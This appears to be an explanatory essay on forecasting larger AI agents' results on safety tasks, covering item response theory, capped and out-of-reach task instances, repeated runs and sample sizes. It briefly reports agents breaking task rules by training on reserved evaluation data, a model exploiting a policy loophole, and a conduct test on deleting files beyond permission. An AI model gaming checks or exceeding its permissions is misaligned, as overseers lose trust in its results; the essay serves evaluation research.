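# Forecasting where larger AI models will change results on safety-relevant agent tasks

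## Task instances, model size and what a forecast says

One use of AI evaluation, the testing of AI systems on set tasks, is to forecast what stronger models will do from the results of present ones. Researchers often give the same tasks to a small and a large model. If both succeed or both fail, this sometimes, but not always, means that size makes no difference and that a still larger model will do no better. Telling these cases apart can matter a good deal when the tasks bear on safety, such as breaking into a computer or keeping within one's permissions.

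Most of these tests now concern agents. An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that lets the model act over many steps. The scaffold includes the agent's tools, prompts, memory handling and rules for stopping. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together. Each task instance is one specific problem with its own starting state and its own check for success. For example, an instance might be a particular bug in a particular version of a program, with a list of tests that the repaired program must pass, rather than bug fixing in general.

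In this invented example, an evaluator runs an agent once on each of ten task instances, first with a small model in the scaffold and then with a large one.

| Instance | What the agent must do | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a password left in a settings file | pass | pass |
| 2 | Log in to a server with the factory password | pass | pass |
| 3 | Decode a message in a simple cipher | pass | pass |
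| 4 | List the machines on a small network | pass | pass |
| 5 | Break into a web server through a published flaw | fail | pass |
| 6 | Recover a deleted record from a disk | pass | fail |
| 7 | Write a script that extracts a secret key | fail | fail |
| 8 | Read a file on a locked machine | fail | fail |
| 9 | Find an unknown flaw in a small program | fail | fail |
| 10 | Turn a guest account into an administrator's | fail | fail |
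| | **Total** | **5** | **5** |

The bottom row shows no effect of model size because the results on instances 5 and 6 cancel out. Both instances are discordant, meaning that one model solves the instance and the other does not. The large model can break into a web server and the small one cannot, which is the kind of difference the test was meant to find. In the extreme case, two models could each score five out of ten without solving any of the same instances.

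Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Psychometrics* that coding tests have the same problem, because agents fail on different tasks for different reasons and one overall rate hides this. Their remedy starts with records of which agent solved which task. Collecting these records by running one agent through SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software problems, costs $350 to $500 on average.

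A single pass or fail is also partly luck. An agent's success rate on an instance is the probability that it solves that instance in one run, and it may be 90% on one instance and 50% on the next. If both models had a 50% success rate on instance 6, single runs would make it discordant half the time. A model's solve set, the set of instances it solves, therefore means little without a rule for what counts as solving. If an agent with a 30% success rate on an instance gets five runs, the instance has an 83% chance of entering the solve set when the rule requires at least one success, 47% when it requires at least two, and about 0.2% when it requires all five. Where Ge and colleagues had several attempts per task, they counted a task as solved if at least half of the attempts succeeded. That is a sensible rule, but other rules would have given different solve sets from the same runs.

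### When both models get the same result

An instance is *model-limited* if a stronger model would succeed on it more often, with the scaffold and everything else unchanged. It is *task-limited* if a stronger model would succeed at the same rate. These labels are only descriptive, and either one is a prediction until someone can run the stronger model and count its successes.

The two labels do not cover every case, because a stronger model can also score worse. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking problem on which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's writers had foreseen. The check recorded a failure, though a weaker model that missed the loophole might well have passed.

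Eight of the ten rows in the table show no difference between the models, which can happen for several reasons. Instances 1 to 4 are saturated, meaning that current models already solve them almost every time and there is no room for improvement. Suppose that the check for instance 7 looks for the script in a folder that the instructions never name, and that the machine in instance 8 opens only with a code that appears nowhere in the test environment. Both instances are capped, because something outside the model holds the success rate down. Suppose also that instances 9 and 10 have no flaws and are just hard. They are out of reach, meaning that current models fail them but a strong enough model would solve them. Saturated and capped instances are task-limited, while out-of-reach instances are model-limited. Capped and out-of-reach instances look exactly the same in the table.

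Capped instances are common enough that evaluators have learned to suspect them. The unnamed folder is a real example, which Anthropic takes from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a leading model fails a task in every one of many runs, the task is usually broken. With multiple-choice questions, there is sometimes a further clue in how many models choose the same "wrong" answer. For *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, researchers ran six pairs of smaller and larger models and picked out the questions that all twelve models missed. They flagged those on which at least eight models had given the same answer, then read them by hand. Such agreement may mean that the answer key is wrong or that the models share a misconception, so somebody has to read the question. Agent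 tasks seldom provide this clue, because they have no short list of answers from which the models must choose.

Anthropic's rule is good advice for a product team whose suite consists of simple tasks drawn from everyday failures. It is less safe for a suite deliberately filled with tasks at the edge of what would be dangerous. Even if eight out of ten never-solved instances in such a suite were broken, the other two would be the instances to monitor.

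One of the two possible mistakes is also much more serious than the other. An evaluator who mistakes a capped instance for an out-of-reach one will waste effort preparing for an improvement that never comes. An evaluator who mistakes instance 9 for a capped one will report that scaling makes no difference to finding unknown flaws in software, and the next model may then find them before anyone has prepared safeguards. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI is similarly cautious about a single model. It treats the result of a one-off capability test as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use, because better scaffolds and prompting may draw out more ability later. On this view, a model's failure is weak evidence about its own limits and even weaker evidence about its successor's.

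### What counts as a larger model

"Scaling" has several meanings, and a forecast that switches between them can be wrong even if its data are correct. In the narrowest sense, it means giving a model more parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. It can also mean using more training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, which tends to grow along with the parameters and the training data. Below, "model scaling" means making a model stronger in any of these ways.

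In practice, outsiders usually compare successive releases. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), work mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares three releases of Anthropic's Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using the same scaffold, prompts and limits. Even this careful comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, since a developer may also change the data and training methods between releases. Outsiders cannot easily correct for these changes because, as Ge and colleagues note, figures for training compute are unavailable for many models, especially proprietary ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example of how much such changes can matter. If developers use three times as much compute, and better algorithms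 make each unit of compute go three times as far, the "effective" increase is ninefold. Someone who looked only at the amount of compute would see only a threefold increase. Successive releases are therefore a rough stand-in for model scaling, useful mainly because they are available.

Compute spent while working on a task doesn't change the model itself. Evaluators control it mainly through the token budget, which is how many tokens (words or pieces of words) an agent may read and write before it is stopped. An agent may fail only because it ran out of this budget. Extra attempts also use compute. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on a recent version of Terminal-Bench, the best leading systems solve 87.4% of tasks and the strongest small models solve 28.8%. When small models were given repeated tries, however, the gap in which tasks they could solve at all narrowed. This suggests that some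 of the original gap reflected how often the models succeeded, rather than which tasks they were able to solve.

In a forecast about larger models, the model has to change while the scaffold and the token budget stay fixed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, defines a scaling law as a systematic relationship between performance and some variable such as size, data or compute, "in training or inference". This definition doesn't help much here, because it also covers cases where the model stays the same and only the inference compute changes.

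### Capability tests and conduct tests

All ten instances in the table come from capability tests, which measure whether an agent can do something. A standard form in security research is the capture-the-flag task, in which the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. McFadyen and colleagues drew on a set of 71 such tasks.

A conduct test checks whether an agent behaves safely. For example, an agent is told to free up space on a shared disk but has permission to delete only its own files. A colleague's enormous file is taking up much of the space. The agent passes if it leaves that file alone or asks first. Leaving a file alone takes no skill, so the test measures whether the agent does it.

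Researchers usually distinguish capabilities from propensities, or behavioural tendencies. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and gives the example of a model that knows how to explain the making of a bioweapon but refrains. The European code also separates the two, listing offensive cyber skills as a capability and "lawlessness" as a propensity.

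Capability and inclination are harder to separate in actual results. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system that communicates very well but does badly at persuasion tasks because it has little tendency to manipulate. Similarly, an agent that refuses to touch the guest account in instance 10 gets the same "fail" as one that does not know how to proceed. An agent can also pass a conduct test because it lacks the skill to find the colleague's file, and a more capable successor might fail the same test. Forecasters can presume that greater capability helps on a capability test, but on a conduct test they have to allow for change in either direction.

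### The forecast

Developers test new models before release to decide whether they need extra safeguards, but the evidence is often inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached thresholds for knowledge about weapons, although its tests had not shown that it had. Safeguards take time to build, and some tests take longer than the models stay current. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that studies measuring how much a model helps real people do harmful things can last months. It proposes estimating a new model's result from its scores on benchmarks that are cheap to run, using a formula fitted to older models.

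Developers have to make some decisions about a model before it exists. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations. This plan makes sense only if the results of small runs help predict those of large ones. Governments want such information too. Developers who sign the European code commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far, and to stating their assumptions and uncertainties.

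Anthropic's policy lets a forecast alone trigger a threshold. One of its thresholds applies when the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and AI's own contribution to research is a plausible cause. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) defends this use of forecasts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, arguing that by the time benchmark results show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. He objects, however, that the public has the conclusion but not enough of the forecasts to judge it.

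A forecast must be definite enough for others to judge. For each instance *i*, it gives the probability *p*ᵢ(*s*) that an agent built on a model of strength *s*, with a stated scaffold and token budget, passes the check in one run. Strength must be measured separately, for example by training compute or results on other tests. Forecasts commonly relate strength to probability with a logistic curve, which rises from near zero to near one as the model's ability increases relative to the instance's difficulty. An instance is model-limited if *p*ᵢ rises between the present model and the stronger one.

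Adding up the probabilities gives the expected total but loses the forecast for each instance. Suppose a forecaster gives the next model 0.98 on each of instances 1 to 4, 0.9 on instance 5, 0.7 on 6, 0.02 on both 7 and 8, 0.5 on 9 and 0.1 on 10. The expected total is 6.16. A second forecaster who swaps the figures for 7 and 9 expects the same total, but only the first warns that the next model may find unknown flaws in software. The same problem arises on a larger scale. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers can predict a model's aggregate loss, its average error in predicting text, before they train it, but abrupt changes during training prevent them from extrapolating individual capabilities in the same way.

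The forecast of 0.5 on instance 9 could mean two things. The forecaster may expect the next model to solve the instance in about half of its runs, or may be unsure whether the instance is capped and think the model is equally likely to always fail or always succeed. Both beliefs give a 0.5 probability of success on a single run. If an attacker can try five times, the probability of at least one success is 0.97 under the first belief and 0.5 under the second.

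## What two models' results on the same task imply about a larger one

Forecasters take the logistic curve from item response theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed from the 1950s onwards for scoring examinations. The theory explains each right or wrong answer by two hidden quantities, the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and researchers estimate both from a table of which students got which questions right. AI evaluators put agents in place of students and task instances in place of questions. Each instance then has a curve giving its success rate at every ability level, including levels that no present model has reached, but two models supply only two points on that curve.

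### One curve for each instance

In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the success rate depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the agent succeeds half the time. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7. Ge and colleagues apply this formula to coding agents and treat ability as the sum of two numbers, one for the model and one for the scaffold. To forecast the effect of model scaling, one changes only the model's number.

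The Rasch curve always climbs from 0 to 1, which is too optimistic for a broken task. A fuller formula adds a floor *c* and a ceiling *d*:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The floor is the success rate of an agent with no skill at the task. A question with four possible answers has a floor of about 25%, the success rate of random guessing. Most agent tasks have a floor near zero, since random commands rarely repair a program, but a faulty check that accepts an untouched file would put the floor at 100%.

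The ceiling is the success rate that no amount of ability can exceed. The statisticians Barton and Lord added it to the formula in 1981 to allow for able students who slip on easy questions, according to *Gibbs-Slice Sampling Algorithm for Estimating the Four-Parameter Logistic Model*. They rescored thousands of students with ceilings of 0.99 and 0.98 and, according to *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, judged the changes too small to matter in practice. The ceiling matters much more for agent tasks because it can be zero.

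In this formula, a saturated instance has a difficulty far below current models' ability and a ceiling near 1. An out-of-reach instance also has a high ceiling, but its difficulty is far above their ability. A capped instance has a low ceiling, whatever its difficulty. The table gives success rates for some invented instances, all with a floor of zero.

| Instance | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 5 |
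|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated (difficulty −4) | 98% | 99% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| Within range (difficulty 0.5) | 38% | 62% | 82% | 99% |
| Out of reach (difficulty 5) | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 50% |
| Partly capped (difficulty 0.5, ceiling 40%) | 15% | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| Fully capped (ceiling 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the out-of-reach instance, the model of ability 2 succeeds seven times as often as the model of ability 0, but an evaluator who gives each model ten runs will quite likely see no success from either. On the partly capped instance, an evaluator could expect too much from a larger model, because the instance is model-limited at first and weak models improve on it quickly. Above ability 2 little improvement remains, and the instance becomes task-limited at a success rate of 40%.

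### Why shared failure leaves the cause open

Suppose an evaluator runs the models of ability 0 and 1 ten times each on one instance, and all twenty runs fail. If the instance is fully capped, this result was certain. If its difficulty is 5, the result had a probability of (1 − 0.0067)¹⁰ × (1 − 0.018)¹⁰, or about 0.78. The twenty failures therefore favour the capped explanation by a factor of only 1.28. An evaluator who was 80% sure beforehand that the instance was fully capped, with a difficulty of 5 as the only alternative, should now be 84% sure. If the alternative is a difficulty of 10, the failures provide almost no evidence, because they would happen 99.8% of the time at that difficulty.

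More runs would help to rule out a difficulty of 5, but for any number of runs, some difficulty is high enough to make failure on all of them nearly certain. This causes trouble when researchers fit the curves. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted them to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They explain that when an item is too hard to separate the models, its estimated difficulty tends to infinity. Before fitting, they removed every item on which all the models had the same result, since such items don't help distinguish those models. That is reasonable for comparing present models, but a forecaster who did the same would discard the instances on which the next model might do something new.

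One alternative is to keep these items and estimate a ceiling on the chance of a correct answer to each, which *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, by Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, calls the item's feasibility. Their example is a question that asks who the first president was and has Rajendra Prasad as its official answer, though nobody can know that the question means India. Their statistical model gives a low ceiling to an item that a large fraction of systems get wrong. They tried this on a reading-comprehension test where 80% of the answers were correct, so widespread failure was unusual and a fair reason to suspect an item. But if every model fails a task at the edge of what agents can do, a low ceiling and a high difficulty fit the results about equally well, and the estimate depends on what the researchers assumed before they saw any data.

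Even when both models sometimes succeed, their results may not show how well a larger model will do. Suppose the evaluator knows their success rates exactly, 20% at ability 0 and 30% at ability 1. With a floor of zero, the formula above implies a ceiling of 42%, and a model of ability 5 would also succeed about 42% of the time. But the formula assumes that all instances respond equally sharply to ability. Many researchers instead give each instance its own slope, a number that multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that slopes differed roughly tenfold within every benchmark. With a slope of 0.54 and no ceiling below 1, the curve passes through the same 20% and 30%, but the model of ability 5 succeeds 79% of the time. Testing a third model of ability 2 would barely help distinguish the two explanations, because they predict success rates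 of 37% and 42% for it.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) had this problem with real agents in *APIFlow-Bench*. They gave 19 models chains of up to 20 dependent jobs on simulated web services. On 18 of the 226 chains, every model failed all five of its runs, or 95 failures per chain. A reference solution passes the check on each of the 18, so none is impossible. However, the check also tests for intermediate steps that the instructions do not state, and Wan and colleagues leave open whether the models failed for that reason or for lack of skill.

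The failures prove little. At 95% confidence, zero successes among 19 models is still compatible with a chance as high as 14.6% that a model of this kind would pass a given chain at least once in five runs. Many of the models share a developer, and counting only the roughly seven separate training pipelines behind them raises the figure to 34.8%. On another chain with the same kind of unstated requirement, one run in 95 succeeded. This suggests that missing information doesn't always prevent success, since a stronger model may be better at guessing what the task's writers had in mind.

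### Smooth totals from abrupt changes

Totals are often much easier to forecast than single instances. Suppose a task has 100 instances, with difficulties of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10, and an agent nearly always fails an instance if its ability is just below the difficulty and nearly always succeeds if its ability is just above. A model of ability 3.05 solves 30 instances and a model of ability 4.05 solves 40. A straight line through these totals correctly predicts 50 for a model of ability 5.05. The result on each instance changes abruptly, but the changes happen at different abilities, so the total rises in almost a straight line.

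The expected total at a given ability is the sum of all the curves at that point. If the curves are steep, it is the number of uncapped instances with a difficulty below that ability. A smooth total therefore reflects how evenly the test's writers happened to spread the difficulties, and it would be just as smooth if the instances swapped difficulties.

This is why the straight line doesn't help predict which ten instances will be solved next. A forecaster who knows that ten of the 60 unsolved instances will be solved, but not how hard each one is, can only give each a one-in-six chance, and there are about 75 billion possible sets of ten.

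Even the total number of instances solved is predictable only while solvable ones remain. Suppose no model can solve 55 of the 60 unsolved instances. The results so far would be the same, with 30 solved and then 40, but no future model could solve more than 45.

In agent tests that varied working time or token budget but kept the model fixed, irregular curves on single tasks have produced smooth averages. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports on five leading models that worked on 134 tasks, with three 12-hour trials for each model on each task. Curves for single tasks included long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and relapses, while the averages across tasks followed a smooth S-shape. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, uses the curves of individual tasks to explain why the total success rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the token budget.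 It adds that new models unlock new tasks that are hard to predict. These results support the arithmetic of averaging, but they can't show that totals also rise smoothly with model size, because that depends on how much each generation of models improves.

### Success over many steps

Task length is one reason to expect steep curves. An agent that must get all *n* steps of a task right, with an independent probability *q* of success on each, completes the task with probability *q*ⁿ. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) compares a model that gets 95% of steps right with one that gets 99% right. The models differ by only four percentage points on a single step, but over 20 steps they succeed 36% and 82% of the time.

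A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.5% right completes it 61% of the time. On a 1,000-step task, their success rates would be 0.004% and 0.7%. If an evaluator ran each model ten times on the longer task, there would be a 94% chance that every run failed, and performance would appear capped at zero. A model that got 99.9% of steps right would complete the longer task 37% of the time. Two models can therefore fail every run of a long task even though an ordinary improvement in reliability would be enough to solve it.

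The same multiplication shows how a cap works. If one of the 100 steps needs a password that appears nowhere in the environment, the chance of completing that step is zero, so the chance of completing the whole task is also zero, however reliable the model is on the other 99.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a version of this rule that doesn't require counting steps. It measures a task's length by the time a human needs for it and assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The rule predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life.

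The steps in a task are seldom independent, however. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time. Both succeed 25% of the time if they are independent, 50% if they always succeed or fail together, and never if success on one always means failure on the other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that early errors can affect later decisions, so steps tend to succeed or fail together. Multiplying their separate success rates then underestimates the success rate for the whole task.

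The error can be large. Wan and colleagues multiplied the success rates of the separate jobs in their 20-job chains, leaving out most of the chains that no model had solved. This gave a predicted completion rate of 41%, but the agents completed 74%. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because the check on a whole chain skips some intermediate work that the checks on separate jobs examine. Wan and colleagues think the rest reflects correlated competence, meaning that a model that succeeds at the early part of a chain usually succeeds at the later part too.

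Errors also seem to make later errors more likely. In one set of runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites, a coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that difference may arise because edits fail more often on harder problems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a manual review of failed runs from three agent benchmarks, in which roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures looked like cases where earlier errors had led to later ones. These percentages are rough because whether a step was correct is often a matter of judgement. The multiplication rule also fails for an agent that notices and repairs its errors, because the agent can fail a step and still complete the task.

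A plot of success against task length is not enough to establish such effects. Later analyses of the kind of data Ord had used fitted curves on which the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and Ord gave up the assumption of a constant rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these curves cannot establish a falling rate either, because they pool different tasks. For example, an agent might have a 50% chance of getting through each hour without a fatal error on half of all tasks, and a 95% chance on the other half. It would then fail in 27.5% of runs in the first hour, but in only 5% of the runs that reach the tenth hour. The overall rate falls because nearly all the remaining runs are on the easier tasks, even though the rate within each task is constant. Zhao proves that a curve of the usual form, if it is shallow enough, fits tasks with falling, constant or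 rising failure rates equally well. Repeated runs of the same tasks can narrow down the possibilities, but only under further assumptions.

One of these assumptions is that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task with the same steps. Zhao tested this directly with chains of small sums, each using the result of the one before. The 24-step chain was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task and in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued. With a second model and tasks twice as long, the difference was over 30 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have caused a large part of the difference.

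Correlation between steps makes the multiplication rule underestimate success on long tasks, while the extra difficulty that Zhao measured makes it overestimate success. These errors may not cancel, and their balance may differ between models. The rule explains why a small gain per step can greatly change the result on a long task, but an evaluator who needs a figure for a particular length has to run the agent on tasks of that length.

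### Checking the assumptions

All the curves so far assume that each model's ability is a single point on one scale. Evaluators can check this assumption against discordant instances. In the Rasch model, the odds that the stronger model solved a discordant instance are exp(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the abilities of the stronger and the weaker model. Because the instance's difficulty cancels out, if two models are one unit apart and each has one run, the stronger model should solve about 73% of the discordant instances, whether they are easy or hard.

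The weaker model will win the other 27% by luck alone, so a few such wins are no reason to abandon the single scale. The evaluator would have better reason to abandon it if the weaker model's wins all came from one kind of task, such as recovering deleted files, or if that model kept winning the same instances when the evaluator ran them again.

How well one number summarizes a model's ability depends on the test. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examines a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Across language models, ability in science and technical subjects correlated at 0.965 with ability in the other subjects. Giving each model two abilities instead of one still improved predictions of about 700,000 answers held back from the fit. The improvement was statistically clear but tiny for any single answer, so one number predicts answers on this exam almost as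 well as two.

Using a single ability score loses much more information on the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied than on the academic exam. Most of these benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. A single ability explained 47% of the variation among models and fitted poorly, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so those that scored high on one benchmark tended to score low on another. Calling a model "stronger" therefore doesn't tell us which of these scores will be higher. Agent tasks in computer security may behave more like the academic exam, but they draw on several skills, so an evaluator should check that one scale fits before relying on it.

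The formula also rules out any fall in the success rate as ability grows. But stronger models sometimes do worse, as on the flight-booking problem where a model found a loophole. To find such items, Rodriguez and colleagues allowed slopes to be negative. The most negative slope was for a question about why demand for rentals had decreased, whose official answer was that demand for better housing had increased. They read 60 questions by hand, including ten chosen for their very negative slopes, and found that such slopes were a sign of a bad question, although the three readers agreed only modestly on which questions were bad. A negative slope on a capability test is therefore a good reason to inspect the check, but on a conduct test it may be a real warning that stronger models behave less safely, which an evaluator would lose by deleting the instance as faulty.

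A forecast also needs the next model to lie on the same scale as the old ones. Ability has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so researchers have to fix the scale by convention. But whether the instances keep their relative difficulties for a different group of models is an empirical question. A new training method might make attacks on web servers much easier and leave the recovery of deleted files as hard as before. The old difficulty estimates would then be wrong for the new model, however accurate they were for the earlier ones.

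Once the new model exists, evaluators can test whether the scale has shifted by estimating the model's ability from half of the instances and predicting its results on the rest. If the prediction errors cluster in one kind of task, the scale has shifted. Until the model exists, evaluators need a separate measure of its strength, because Ge and colleagues' method cannot predict results for a model that is not in its data.

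Success on this test would still leave the never-solved instances uncertain, because the old models' failures give only a lower limit on how difficult those instances are. Suppose a model of ability 2 fails an instance in all ten runs. If the instance is not capped, its difficulty is above about 3 at 95% confidence. A successor of ability 3 might therefore solve it in nearly half of its runs, or in none.

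## Repeated runs and the sample sizes a forecast needs

If a model fails an instance ten times, its true success rate on that instance could still be well above zero, and narrowing the range takes more runs. A forecast about larger models also depends on how many instances and models an evaluator has tested, and extra runs can't make up for too few of either. A hundred runs on one instance reveal little about other instances, and more runs of the same two models add no data from other models.

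### How much a total changes between identical runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when it repeats the same benchmark. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, making 60,000 attempts in total. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A three-point difference between two agents that were each run once on the benchmark may therefore be due to chance.

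Repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token, because rounding and the way servers group requests can change which token comes out on top. At this setting, Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized model, scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% in one scaffold. Small differences grow because each step builds on the ones before it. In two runs on the same change to Django, a web framework, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. One run then continued with "Let me search", put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The other continued with "Let me check" and succeeded.

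From the spread between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of each agent an evaluator needs:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs, and Δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the agents are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ (80% power). With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

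These numbers apply to the total over 500 tasks. Nine runs of the whole test give 4,500 results per agent, and good luck on some tasks offsets bad luck on others, but each task gets only nine results. Results on single tasks were also much less stable than the totals. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved an average of 34% of the tasks per run with one scaffold. In five runs it would solve 53% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results would be mixed on more than a third of the tasks.

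### Runs on one instance

If an agent fails an instance *n* times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence, because at that rate *n* straight failures would happen 5% of the time.

| Runs, all failed | Success rate could be as high as | Chance of at least one success in five tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 20 | 14% | 53% |
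| 59 | 5% | 22% |

On a security task, even 59 straight failures leave open a 22% chance that an attacker with five tries would get in.

Some common formulas hide the uncertainty in a measured success rate. The usual standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of runs. If every run fails, the formula gives zero, which would mean that the evaluator knew the true rate exactly. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn against that interpretation in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

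Comparing two models on one instance takes even more runs. If a small model succeeds 30% of the time and a large one 60%, an evaluator needs about 42 runs of each to detect the difference with 80% power. With ten runs of each, the same test would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Any significant result would also overestimate the difference, because with ten runs the observed gap must be at least 40 points to be significant, and the true gap is 30.

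*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a gap between two agent configurations that was entirely luck. In single runs on five tasks, one configuration led by 0.300 on one of the tasks. Jarmak then ran each configuration three times, and both scored 0.800 on that task every time, so the earlier lead came from one unusually low score.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with its smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The researchers ran each model 52 times in each of three scaffolds and scored each result on a million flights that the agents never saw. They excluded runs that broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. This mattered because the seven highest scores in the main set of 312 runs all came from rule-breaking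 runs.

The larger model was better on average by seven standard errors. But the gap was only 0.87 times the standard deviation between runs of the same agent, so an evaluator who ran each model once would have found the smaller model ahead 28% of the time. Detecting the gap with 80% power takes about 21 runs of each model, and telling two of the scaffolds apart takes 39 to 113 runs. On flights from a later year, the gap shrank and detecting it would take about 82 runs.

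Because these scores were graded rather than pass/fail, detecting the difference between the two models takes about 21 runs of each. It would take about 34 if the check had recorded only whether a result cleared a pass mark halfway between the models' averages. This assumes the scores follow a bell curve, in which case the smaller model would pass about 33% of the time and the larger one 67%.

An evaluator can also run each task many times and still miss a difference between models because of how they summarize the results. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model on about 500 simulated business tasks before and after further reinforcement learning. The average success rate rose by between 4 and 14.5 points in all five business areas, but the share of tasks the model could solve at least once in 20 attempts barely changed. If one success in 20 counts as solving a task, the two versions would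 have nearly the same solve set, although one succeeds noticeably more often.

### Instances and paired comparison

Suppose each model's result on an instance never varies between runs, and a small and a large model get the same result on each of 20 instances. At 95% confidence, the models could still differ on up to about 14% of the population from which the evaluator drew those instances. With 100 instances and no differences, the limit is about 3%. The formula is the same as for failed runs, with instances in place of runs.

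A standard sample-size calculation assumes independent random draws, which test suites rarely provide. Tasks from the same source tend to be alike, so 20 of them may give only as much information as a few independent ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined whether MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, was big enough to separate each of its top ten models from the next. When the questions were treated as independent, the exam was too small for four of the nine pairs. Allowing for similarity within each subject raised that to six. Experts also choose the tasks in safety suites by hand, and no number of runs can correct an unrepresentative choice.

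There is also no standard number of tasks that is enough. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) reports that an evaluator needs 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, but 90% of those in SWE-bench Verified, to reach mostly the same decisions between agents as the whole benchmark would give.

Giving both models the same instances makes a comparison more precise, because neither model can benefit from an easier set. McNemar's test is the standard method for paired pass-or-fail results. It uses only the discordant instances, which one model passes and the other fails, and tests whether they split more unevenly between the models than chance would predict. In both invented cases below, the large model passes 55 of 100 instances and the small model passes 45.

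| | Both pass | Both fail | Only large passes | Only small passes | Probability of so uneven a split by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 40 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 4% |
| Case B | 25 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 20% |

The lead of ten instances is convincing in case A and weak in case B, although the totals are identical.

The test can hardly detect a difference between models when few instances are discordant. Even five that all favour the large model are not significant at the 5% level, since five coin tosses all land the same way 6% of the time. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which compares AI and human judges on at most eight recordings per condition, treats such five-to-nil splits as signs of too little data rather than evidence of no difference. If two models are one unit of ability apart, the Rasch model predicts that 73% of discordant instances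 will favour the stronger one. Detecting that split with 80% power takes about 35 discordant instances, or 175 instances in all if a fifth of them are discordant.

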